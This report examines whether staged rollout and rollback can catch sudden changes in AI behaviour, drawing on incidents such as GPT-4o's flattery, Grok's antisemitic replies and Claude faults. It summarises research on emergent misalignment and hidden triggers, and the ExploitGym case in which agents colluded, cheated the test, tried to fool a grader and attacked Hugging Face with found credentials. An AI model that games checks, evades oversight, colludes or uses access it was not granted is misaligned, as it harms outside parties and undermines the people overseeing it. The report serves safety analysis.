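# Can staged rollout and rollback keep up with abrupt shifts in deployed AI behaviour?

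## What are staged rollout and rollback, and what do they assume?

Staged rollout means releasing a change to a growing share of users or tasks, with a check before each increase. Rollback means returning a service to an earlier version when a check fails or a problem appears later. Companies that run large online services release ordinary software this way, and AI developers have adopted the method for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Because a language model's behaviour comes from training on data, developers can't check it by reading the code and have to try the model out, first on tests and then on people.

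### From finished training to every user

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, describes the steps between training a chatbot update and releasing it to the public. In offline evaluations, staff run the new model on stored questions in mathematics, coding and conversation and score the answers, with no users involved. Experienced employees also talk to it at length, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", to catch faults that the scores don't cover. Safety evaluations can block the launch. For the most capable models, they include tests for dangerous skills, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful behaviour. In spring 2025 OpenAI also measured deception and hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods),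 but mostly to track progress. In the same post, it promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to stop a release.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a newer step, which tests the candidate model on old conversations. Engineers take recent exchanges from the live service, remove the old model's reply, have the candidate write another, and count how often the new replies show bad behaviour. Half of the predicted rates were within a factor of 1.5 of the rates OpenAI measured in real use. But the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. On a service that handles 100 million messages a day, a fault just below that rate would still occur about 500 times a day.

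Expert trials can include people outside the company. Anthropic gives a small group of business customers a pre-release model a few days before launch and uses their criticism to shape the version it releases, according to its *Behind the model launch* (2026). For Claude Opus 4.6, the testers included lawyers at the legal software firm Harvey and engineers at Shopify. They mainly wanted to know what the model could do for their own products, so the trial was a better test of usefulness than of rare misbehaviour. A developer may also cancel a model before it reaches outside testers, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in internal testing (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, 2026).

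Ordinary users first use the model in an A/B test. The company gives the new version to a small number of them and compares them with users on the old version, looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers and patterns of use. A canary is the small first group that receives a change before everyone else. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its guidance for reliability engineers, describes canarying as effectively a form of A/B testing, since both compare a group on the new version with a control group on the old. People mostly use A/B tests to learn which version users prefer, and canaries to learn whether the new version is broken. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company also deploys to small canary groups first, alongside benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks.

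Engineers then wait before each increase. Microsoft calls this pause "bake time" in its guidance on safe deployment, and considers 24 hours enough for most faults to appear, provided the period includes peak use. Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* adds that the pauses should last hours and days, not minutes, and should lengthen with each group. One large Microsoft team widens its releases through five "rings": its own colleagues, then customers who use a broad range of the product, then public accounts, preferably free ones, then large internal accounts and European customers, and finally everyone else. The team expects a different sort of fault in each ring, so the choice of people matters as well as their number.

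OpenAI moved faster with the GPT-4o update. It began the rollout on a Thursday, finished on Friday, and spent the next two days monitoring the update after it had reached every user.

### What a rollback puts back

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes the behaviour users see as a function of code, data, the model's learned parameters, the prompt and the computing environment. To restore last month's behaviour, engineers must restore every one of these components that has changed since. In practice they usually reverse only one, and the components differ a good deal in how fast they change.

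Rolling back the model means sending users' requests to the previous set of parameters. For GPT-4o this took OpenAI around 24 hours, because engineers had to keep the service stable while they moved the traffic. The system prompt is a block of standing instructions that the company places ahead of every conversation, and changing it means editing text. OpenAI edited the prompt late on the Sunday night as a stopgap, then started the model rollback on the Monday. Ordinary code around the model and prompt controls how much of a conversation the model receives, how long it may reason before answering, and how the service picks each word from the model's probabilities.

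People can easily blame the wrong layer. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problems to three changes outside the models. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, shipped a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn of some sessions, and added a line to the system prompt that limited most final answers to 100 words. It reversed the setting, fixed the bug and removed the line on three separate dates. Restoring an older model would not have fixed any of these problems. In the similar failures covered by its earlier postmortem, Anthropic withdrew faulty server settings and word-selection code and left the models alone.

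A person or program also has to decide whether to roll back. Under the Australian Government's *Statement 36*, part of a standard for AI systems in public agencies, an agency should automatically return to the last stable version after critical failures it has defined in advance, and leave all other failures to human judgment. With language models, a great many failures require human judgment. Drawing on work at Microsoft, Burns (2025) explains in *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models* that this is because releases rarely give a clear "working" or "broken" signal. A new model or prompt improves some answers and worsens others, so engineers have to measure quality across many conversations before they know whether to roll back.

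### The case for releasing in stages

Engineers cannot make a test environment identical to the real service or try every situation in advance. Google concludes that some defects will reach users, but that engineers can choose how many users are exposed. In its example, a new version fails 20% of the requests it receives. If the version runs only on a canary that receives 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail instead of the 20% that would fail in a full release, and the engineers still find out that it is broken. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report an estimate from the navigation app Waze that canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users notice.

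Two outages in late 2025 at Cloudflare, a company whose network carries traffic for other firms' websites, offer something close to a controlled comparison of staged and unstaged release. Cloudflare released its software in stages, to employees first and then to free customers, and reversed a release automatically if the measurements went wrong. It sent changes of settings to the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that on 18 November an automatic update to the AI system that identifies bots caused failures across the network for about two hours and ten minutes, and that on 5 December another change of settings cut off 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Both changes had gone out without stages. A year earlier, ASD's ACSC (2024), the Australian government's cyber security centre, had joined American agencies in advising software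 makers to release changes of settings in defined phases, as they would code. Cloudflare now does so for most of its internal changes, and in May 2026 it said that the November fault would today affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. This is the company's own forecast, but the mechanism behind it is convincing.

AI developers also use staged rollout to learn how their systems behave in use. In what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, a developer releases a system in limited form, learns from what happens, and applies the lessons to the next one. About two years after it opened its GPT-3 model to outside developers in 2020, OpenAI reported that misuse had often taken different forms from the ones it had feared most, and that it could not have learned this from research alone. OpenAI's most recent argument for this approach, *Safety and alignment in an era of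 long-horizon models* (2026), describes limited internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. Staff saw unwanted behaviour that none of the existing evaluations had captured. They paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior," the company wrote, and this evidence supports the claim. Keeping the release small limited the damage, and the incidents led to tests that nobody had known to write.

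OpenAI openly states the premise of this argument in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which contrasts a "discontinuous" world, in which powerful AI arrives at a single moment, with a "continuous" one, in which each system is a step beyond the last and experience with today's system helps make tomorrow's safe. OpenAI has come to hold the continuous view, which concerns successive generations of models. Staged rollout needs a similar claim about successive stages of a single release, namely that a model's behaviour among a thousand users is a fair guide to its behaviour among a million. This second claim could fail even if AI progressed smoothly from year to year, because a model already released to everyone could still change its behaviour in an afternoon.

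### Drift and jumps

Drift is a change in behaviour that builds up in steps small enough for someone to see and correct on the way. Imagine an online shop whose AI assistant handles refunds. In the first week it wrongly grants 2% of requests, in the second week 3%, in the third 4%. A manager who reads the weekly figures can step in long before the losses matter. (Engineers often use the word more narrowly, as Alenezi does, for a decline that sets in although nobody has altered any part of the system, because the world has moved away from the data on which the model learned.)

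A jump is a large change between one observation and the next, however close together the observations are. Suppose customers of the same shop start to upload a new kind of digital receipt. At noon the assistant is rejecting nearly all improper claims, and a minute later it is approving every claim that comes with such a receipt. Even if the manager replaced the weekly report with one for every minute, none would show a figure halfway between. Cloudflare's November failure was also a jump, because the network stopped working within seconds of the update.

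More frequent checks therefore help a great deal against drift, but against a jump they only shorten the time until somebody notices. Timing matters as much as suddenness. A jump during the canary stage is about the easiest failure to spot, because the canary and control groups diverge at once, and it harms few people. The same jump a month after full release affects everyone, and no control group remains on the old version for comparison.

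### Four assumptions and a formula

Staged rollout and rollback protect users to the extent that four things hold.

1. The failure shows at small exposure, exposure being the number of users, tasks or actions that a failure can reach at a given moment. Google's engineers note that performance defects typically appear only under heavy load. Microsoft, which built an automated watchdog named Gandalf to stop bad rollouts on its Azure cloud service, admits that some faults are too faint in any one cluster of machines for a local monitor to pick up.
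2. The failure shows before the next increase. A day's wait is enough for most faults in Microsoft's experience, but some on Azure take several days to appear.
3. Reversal is quick. The engineers need an earlier version that still works, and they need to know which layer to reverse.
4. Reversal ends the harm. Microsoft warns that rolling back changes to stored data can be complex, and an email that an AI assistant has already sent stays sent.

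A simple formula connects these conditions to the damage:

*loss = exposure × harm per exposed unit per hour × reaction time + harm that remains after reversal*

Reaction time runs from the start of a failure until someone has stopped it, so it includes detection, decision and reversal. Suppose the shop has 100,000 customers and gives a new version of its assistant to 1,000 of them. A fault costs $1 per customer per hour, and the old version is restored after four hours, so the shop loses 1,000 × $1 × 4 = $4,000. It also loses $1,000 in payments it cannot recover, which brings the total to $5,000. If the same fault began after full release, with the same reaction time and with unrecoverable payments rising in proportion to the number of customers, the loss would be $500,000.

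The canary saves the shop $495,000 here, but only because the fault appeared while the canary was running. Once the assistant serves everyone, the shop has to rely on reacting quickly. Cutting the reaction time from four hours to two saves $200,000, but it doesn't prevent the $100,000 in lost payments if those went out in the first hour.

The multiplication also works only if exposure stays constant during the reaction time. Otherwise, the shop has to add up the cost hour by hour. If the shop sees nothing wrong and widens the release from 1,000 customers to 10,000 two hours into the failure, the cost of the four hours before reversal rises from $4,000 to $22,000, even though the severity of the fault and the engineers' speed are unchanged.

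## How long have AI companies taken to notice and reverse a bad change?

Between April 2025 and April 2026, three AI companies released changes that made their chatbots worse, and later published dates precise enough to show how long they took to react. OpenAI described the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. Anthropic described one set of faults in the servers that run Claude and another in Claude Code. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, explained why its chatbot Grok had praised Hitler on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's statement at length.

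These accounts cover eight changes. The table shows the time from the day a change first reached users to the day the company withdrew or repaired it, and the last column gives the slowest step. Detection includes finding the cause, because engineers who know only that users are unhappy usually can't tell what to reverse.

| Change | Live | Exposure | Who noticed first | Time until reversed | Slowest step |
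|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: flattering update | 24–29 April 2025 | ChatGPT, with 500 million weekly users | Expert testers before launch, then users | About 5 days | Detection |
| Grok: old instructions restored | 7–8 July 2025 | Grok's replies on X | Readers of X; xAI staff the next morning | 16 hours | Probably detection |
| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August–4 September 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | Users | 30 days, and 12 more to finish installing the repair on most platforms | Detection |
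| Claude: stray characters in answers | 25 August–2 September 2025 | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | Users | Up to 8 days | Detection |
| Claude: faulty choice of words | 26 August–12 September 2025 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 | Anthropic for Haiku, users for Opus | 9 days for Haiku, 17 for Opus | Detection |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March–7 April 2026 | Everyone who kept the default | Users | 34 days | Decision |
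| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 26 March–10 April 2026 | Sessions resumed after an idle hour | Users | 15 days | Detection |
| Claude Code: limits on answer length | 16–20 April 2026 | Users of three models | Anthropic, while investigating complaints | 4 days | Detection |

Grok's fault was the only one of the eight that the company responsible recognised as a mistake within a day. The 24-hour pause that Microsoft considers long enough for most faults would have ended too early to catch the other seven, unless the engineers had been measuring something that revealed them.

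### Conspicuous failures took hours or days

Before OpenAI launched a new version of GPT-4o, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the offline evaluations looked good and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. It later described the decision to launch as "the wrong call".

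The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check. The A/B test used the same kind of ratings, and a model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good for people. OpenAI also admitted in its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of the chatbot changes over time, which a brief test can't reveal much about.

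OpenAI did not announce the update, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Users noticed anyway and mocked the chatbot on social media. By Sunday 27 April, three days after the rollout began, staff could see that something was wrong. CTV News reported that chief executive Sam Altman had publicly called the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI edited the prompt on Sunday night and began the rollback on Monday. On Tuesday, Altman announced that free users had the old version back and that paying subscribers would follow, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025). OpenAI therefore took about three days to detect the problem, less than one to decide to reverse the change, and about one more to reverse it. If it had heeded the testers, it would only have had to delay the launch.

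Grok's failure was easier to notice. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an xAI code update restored some retired instructions to Grok. These included not being "afraid to offend people who are politically correct", matching the tone of the post it was answering, and replying "just like a human". Grok then joined in with hate speech in threads that already contained it. Staff noticed the next morning, and xAI switched off the replies at about 3 p.m., 16 hours after the update.

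xAI took between seven and 13 hours to notice the problem and a further three to nine to stop it, if "morning" means some time between 6 a.m. and noon. The update went live late at night, which probably made the problem slower to notice. The delay in stopping it is harder to excuse. xAI ran a series of experiments to find the lines responsible, but a company can switch off a chatbot's replies before it knows why they are bad.

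The account that Engadget quotes doesn't mention a canary group or a test that the update had to pass. xAI had a similar failure in May, when Grok denied the Holocaust after what the company called an "unauthorized modification". xAI then promised that nobody could change Grok's prompts without review, according to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). In July the bad instructions arrived through a code update, which a review of prompt edits can easily miss. Releasing the update to a canary group and waiting a day might well have caught them, although staff would have had fewer replies to judge by than after a full release.

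### Faint failures took up to five weeks

On 5 August 2025, a routing fault began sending 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in much longer texts. Those requests got worse answers. For 24 days the fault acted as an accidental canary release, with a small share of traffic running on a broken configuration while the rest ran normally, but nobody at Anthropic recognised the difference.

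Then, on 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the spreading of requests across servers. The change didn't alter the original fault, but it unintentionally sent far more requests to the wrong machines. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, 20 times the original share. With steady traffic, about 29 hours at that rate would misroute as many requests as the previous 24 days had.

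A fault that affects a small share of requests can also affect a large share of users. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. If every message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 50 messages would have a one-in-three chance of having at least one misrouted. In practice the chances were not independent, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server. Some people therefore got repeated bad answers while others saw nothing unusual, so their reports contradicted each other.

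Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August 2025. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other began when engineers removed a workaround that Anthropic had written in December 2024, after finding that its software sometimes dropped the most probable next word. The engineers believed they had fixed the underlying cause, but removing the workaround exposed a deeper bug in the way the system looked up the most probable words. This bug depended on how many requests a chip was handling together, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

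None of Anthropic's usual checks, including canaries, caught these faults. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final score on a task can look normal. The scores also varied a good deal from run to run, which made a small decline hard to see. Engineers mostly saw averages rather than the bad answers users could see, and Anthropic's privacy rules restrict when engineers may read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback.

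But users' complaints were also weak evidence. The first ones, in early August, looked like ordinary variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not investigate until late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) remarked in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that people often complain that a model has got worse when nothing has changed. That October, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, had deteriorated. Tibo (2025) reported for the Codex team in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that it had found gradual shifts in behaviour and several small problems, but no single large fault. A company that rolled back its latest change after every wave of complaints would often reverse something harmless.

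The first repairs were incomplete. Anthropic rolled back the server software for Opus 4.1 after 56.5 hours, by Willison's account, but Sonnet 4 kept producing stray characters for five more days. On 8 September the company announced that it had resolved two separate issues, in a notice reproduced in *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a blog post by an irritated customer. Four days later it made another rollback, for Opus 3, and it eventually counted three faults in total. The routing fix was ready on 4 September but did not reach all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud service until 16 September, and it took longer to reach Amazon's.

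The Claude Code failures of spring 2026 were also subtle, but the delays had different causes. When Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March, its tests had already shown slightly weaker results and much shorter waits, which staff considered a worthwhile trade-off. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, with notices at startup and a new selector, but most people left it on the default. The company restored the old default after 34 days. There was no bug, and the tests had been roughly right, but staff had misjudged what users would prefer and then spent weeks trying to save the decision.

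The lost-reasoning bug was a software error. Anthropic had meant to clear the model's old reasoning only once, to make it cheaper to resume a session after an idle hour. Instead, the bug kept clearing it, so Claude worked with less and less record of why it had chosen its course of action. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Some also used up their allowance faster, which Anthropic attributes to the same bug.

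Human reviewers, automated reviewers and several layers of software tests missed the bug, as did Anthropic's employees, who use Claude Code themselves. Two unrelated experiments made it hard for them to reproduce. One of these, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, hid the bug in most command-line sessions. The engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterwards they had two Claude models review the faulty code along with related code, and Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

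Anthropic tested the limits on answer length for several weeks, found no decline in performance, and added them to the prompt on 16 April. It then ran broader evaluations, removing one line of the prompt at a time to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance, and staff withdrew the limits at once. They probably caught this mistake in four days because they were already investigating users' complaints about the earlier mistakes.

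InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that symptoms varied widely depending on when people used Claude Code and which features they relied on. At least one of the three changes was live on 41 of the 47 days between 4 March and 20 April. Two were live together from 26 March to 7 April, so undoing only one of them then would not have ended the complaints.

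### Outright errors took minutes

AI companies react much faster when a fault stops the service from answering. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a notice on the company's public status page, records a rise in failed requests on 27 November 2026. Anthropic posted the first message at 10:34 UTC and announced a fix six minutes later. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates in ChatGPT Codex* (2025) reports that the company took 55 minutes from identifying a similar problem in July 2025 to full recovery. Both times are measured from when the company identified the problem, so the true reaction times were somewhat longer, but still far shorter than any in the table.

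Software can count the error codes that failed requests return and alert an engineer when the number rises, but it records a flattering answer or slightly worse code as a success. Until OpenAI had a test for sycophancy and Anthropic had one for stray characters, users were often the ones who noticed these problems.

### Other reversals in 2026

The slowest correction on record was to ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin". In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that use of the word had risen by 175%, but staff did not find this especially alarming. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its uses of "goblin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the training for this personality had rewarded metaphors about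 creatures, and that the habit had spread to responses given without it.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, about four months after first measuring the habit. By then the company had begun to train GPT-5.5, which picked up the same habit, and engineers had to add an instruction in Codex to suppress it. This was drift, and OpenAI had measured it early, but nobody thought the early figures were worth acting on. The harm was trivial, but a dangerous habit could enter a model the same way, and a company that found it late would have to correct the next model as well as the current one.

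Companies have also withdrawn policies and features that worked as intended. In June 2026 Anthropic abandoned a policy that had quietly restricted researchers who used Claude Fable 5 to build competing models (Dent, 2026, *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*). That summer Google removed an AI feature from Google Earth after a day, and Meta removed a photo tool from Instagram after a week (Stan, 2026, *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*). These reversals show how quickly a company can act once it wants to, but they are poor evidence about monitoring because the companies were reversing deliberate choices.

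### How much harm did the delays cause?

The companies reversed or repaired all eight changes in the table, and most of the damage was modest. The Claude faults mainly wasted people's time, damaged some code and used up allowances, and in April 2026 Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits as an apology. The routing fault affected few requests from customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds, at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

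GPT-4o and Grok could do more serious harm in less time. OpenAI acknowledged that its update had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, while many people were turning to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Grok published antisemitic posts publicly. Reversing a change also does less for some failures of AI agents, such as the cases Willison (2026) noted in July, when GPT-5.6 mistakenly deleted users' files.

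Each company also tightened its procedures. OpenAI added sycophancy to its launch tests. Anthropic began to test for unexpected characters, and in September 2025 it promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service. These changes are sensible, but they are better suited to catching a repeat of an earlier failure than a new kind. Six months after that promise, Anthropic again relied on users to report problems, because the new faults were in Claude Code, outside the service that delivers the model. It has since promised longer waiting periods and more gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable.

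The public record is too sparse to calculate an average reaction time. Companies tend to publish a detailed account only after many people have complained. Faults that engineers catch in a canary release seldom become public, which makes companies look slower than they are. The record also omits faults that nobody notices, which makes companies look faster.

Most of the published failures were also subtle. The changes took effect quickly, but the loss of quality was small or affected few requests, and the long delays mainly reflect how hard such losses are to notice. Of the eight failures, Grok's was the closest to an abrupt shift, as it went from ordinary replies to praising Hitler within hours. People could hardly have overlooked the change, but xAI still took 16 hours to switch it off.

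## Does the behaviour of deployed AI really shift abruptly?

A single case like Grok's is weak support for a general worry about sudden change. A sceptic could argue that AI behaviour nearly always changes gradually, and that people call a change sudden when they haven't been monitoring the system.

A sudden change could happen in at least four ways. An update could alter many behaviours at once. An unchanged model could receive new inputs or tools. A condition could arise that never occurred while the canary was running. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, could copy one another. The evidence for these routes varies considerably in quality.

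### An update that changes many behaviours at once

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, training it further on a smaller set of examples to teach it a particular job. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, it gave such answers 20% of the time, up from 0% before the training. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it. Researchers call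 the effect emergent misalignment.

The 20% figure overstates how common the bad answers were. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original researchers picked those eight questions for their interesting results, and that a set of 48 questions fixed in advance gave only 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 prompts on GPT-4o and 12 openly available models. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the other 12 showed it consistently, both very large. One of these, DeepSeek-V3.1, was asked to complete a sentence about what it would do to someone who had betrayed it. The version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote that it would go after the person with a gun.

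In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated why training on bad code can lead to threats of violence. They studied GPT-4o with a tool that separates a model's internal activity into millions of features. One feature, which responds to the speech of morally dubious characters, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made such answers rarer in the misaligned models. They propose that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice makes a bad character more likely, along with everything else that character would say. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this with a stronger test. Blocking a small shared part of the model's internal activity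 throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random part of the same size left them at 27.5%.

Whether the change is sharp or gradual during training depends partly on the model and partly on the measure. Schreiber and Goldstein tested DeepSeek-V3.1 at intervals over 40 training steps. In one run, its alignment score stayed level with that of the secure-code version until step 8, by which point it had learned 93% of the coding task, and then fell steeply. The fall may have been more gradual than it appears, because each step used 128 examples and the tests were about five steps apart, leaving some 640 examples between tests.

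Betley and colleagues found a smoother change in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which they tested every 10 training steps. Besides counting bad answers, they measured the probability the model gave to a bad answer, whether or not it chose it. The versions trained on secure and insecure code diverged after about 40 steps, and the probability then rose steadily in the insecure-code version. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared many training runs and found that, in most cases, misalignment increased along a logarithmic curve as the model got better at imitating the harmful examples. Most of this evidence favours a gradual change during training, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the main exception.

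The shape of the training curve hardly matters to users, though, because they never use the half-trained versions. The developer replaces the old model with the finished one, so a change that built up over many training steps reaches users all at once. But this kind of jump happens at release, when a canary can still reveal it.

### The same model in new surroundings

After release, a model's parameters may stay fixed for months while its prompts, tools and users change. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show how much these changes can matter in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. Both models looked safe on the usual test questions, with misaligned answers staying below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture.

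The team then added a system prompt telling the models to answer in a template for a piece of Python code. The instruction was harmless but resembled the training examples. With a mixture that was only 20% insecure code, the rate of misaligned answers rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. If a business customer added such a template to its own prompt, the rate in its service could rise more than tenfold from one request to the next, without any change by the developer.

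OpenAI found a similar gap in its own models after the July 2026 incident described below. It measured how often they broke into off-limits computer systems during a cybersecurity test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when engineers used the system prompt and surrounding software supplied with OpenAI's products. OpenAI reasonably presents this preliminary result as reassurance about those products. It also means that much of the good behaviour comes from the prompt and the software, so a careless edit to either might undo it immediately.

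### A condition that the first stage never met

A model can also misbehave only in situations that do not arise during the canary stage. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do if bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned a fishing trip instead. It also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness, so neither that test nor a canary group whose users never mentioned fish or the sea would have revealed the problem.

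Further training on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation did not reliably remove the problem from models trained on insecure code. Afterwards, the models could pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt contained a cue related to code.

Whether such a fault appears suddenly depends on how quickly the condition that triggers it becomes common. The overall rate of bad answers would drift upwards if questions about fishing slowly became more common, but it would jump if a fishing app added the model to its service. Ordinary software bugs can behave the same way, as when Claude Code lost its reasoning only in sessions that users had resumed after an idle hour.

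The researchers planted the harmful examples in all these experiments, and they describe the setup as small-scale and artificial. They argue that real training data probably contain some bad examples diluted by many good ones, the mixture that produced the hidden triggers. That is plausible, but nobody has yet traced a public failure to such a mixture.

### Agents that copy one another

The best evidence that misbehaviour can spread between agents comes from an internal evaluation at OpenAI, not from a public release. In July 2026 the company ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given software weakness. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but many found one another, cheated together and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

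Two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. The table follows the timeline reconstructed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), with times in UTC. The four-hour figure comes from Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title, and the last row comes from OpenAI.

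| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 July, about 21:00 | The first agents in the records start work |
| 8 July, by 17:00 | Some agents exchange messages on an early, smaller board |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | One agent, stuck on an impossible task, opens the main message board and asks for help |
| 3 hours later | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| Within 4 hours | Agents have a cheat that gives the answer to any task in the test |
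| 6 hours after the board opened | 76 agents have posted 1,953 messages |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials and shares them |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | The same agent finds a way to read files on a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, from about 06:00 | The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack climbs from about 20% to over 90% |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop running at the same time |
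| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |

By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The cheat they found on the first night would have earned them full marks, but they kept going because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their records and disqualify anyone who had cheated. Most of what they did next was meant to fool this nonexistent check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scoring worked.

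The attack spread in large part through copying. Agents that reached the board on 11 July usually joined quickly, even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one model, a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Copies of the same model are likely to respond alike to the same message, so they are a poor check on one another.

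The numbers don't measure copying alone, however. The board gained 53 agents in its first three hours and only 23 in the next three, and much of the later growth came when OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. The test was also unusually likely to provoke cheating. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. A public service seldom puts thousands of agents under such conditions, so the incident is better evidence of how fast agents can copy one another than of how often they will.

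The behaviour began before July. OpenAI's report dates the first message-board post to 12 May, during a training run, and an internal team saw an agent using a board around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to another board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Heavy traffic from agents caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI then paused some of the tests, replaced the affected system and wiped the messages, but the agents found a new way to communicate within about a day of the restart. The research model had trained while the earlier boards existed, and wiping the messages could not remove what it had learned.

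### Can the measurement create the jump?

Researchers have argued for years about whether sudden changes in AI are real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described abilities that appeared only in larger models and could not be predicted by extrapolating from smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the suddenness came from the scoring method, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts. A pass/fail score gives a model no credit for getting closer to the right answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the question as contested, and notes that finer measures, such as the probability of each correct word, improve smoothly where pass/fail scores jump.

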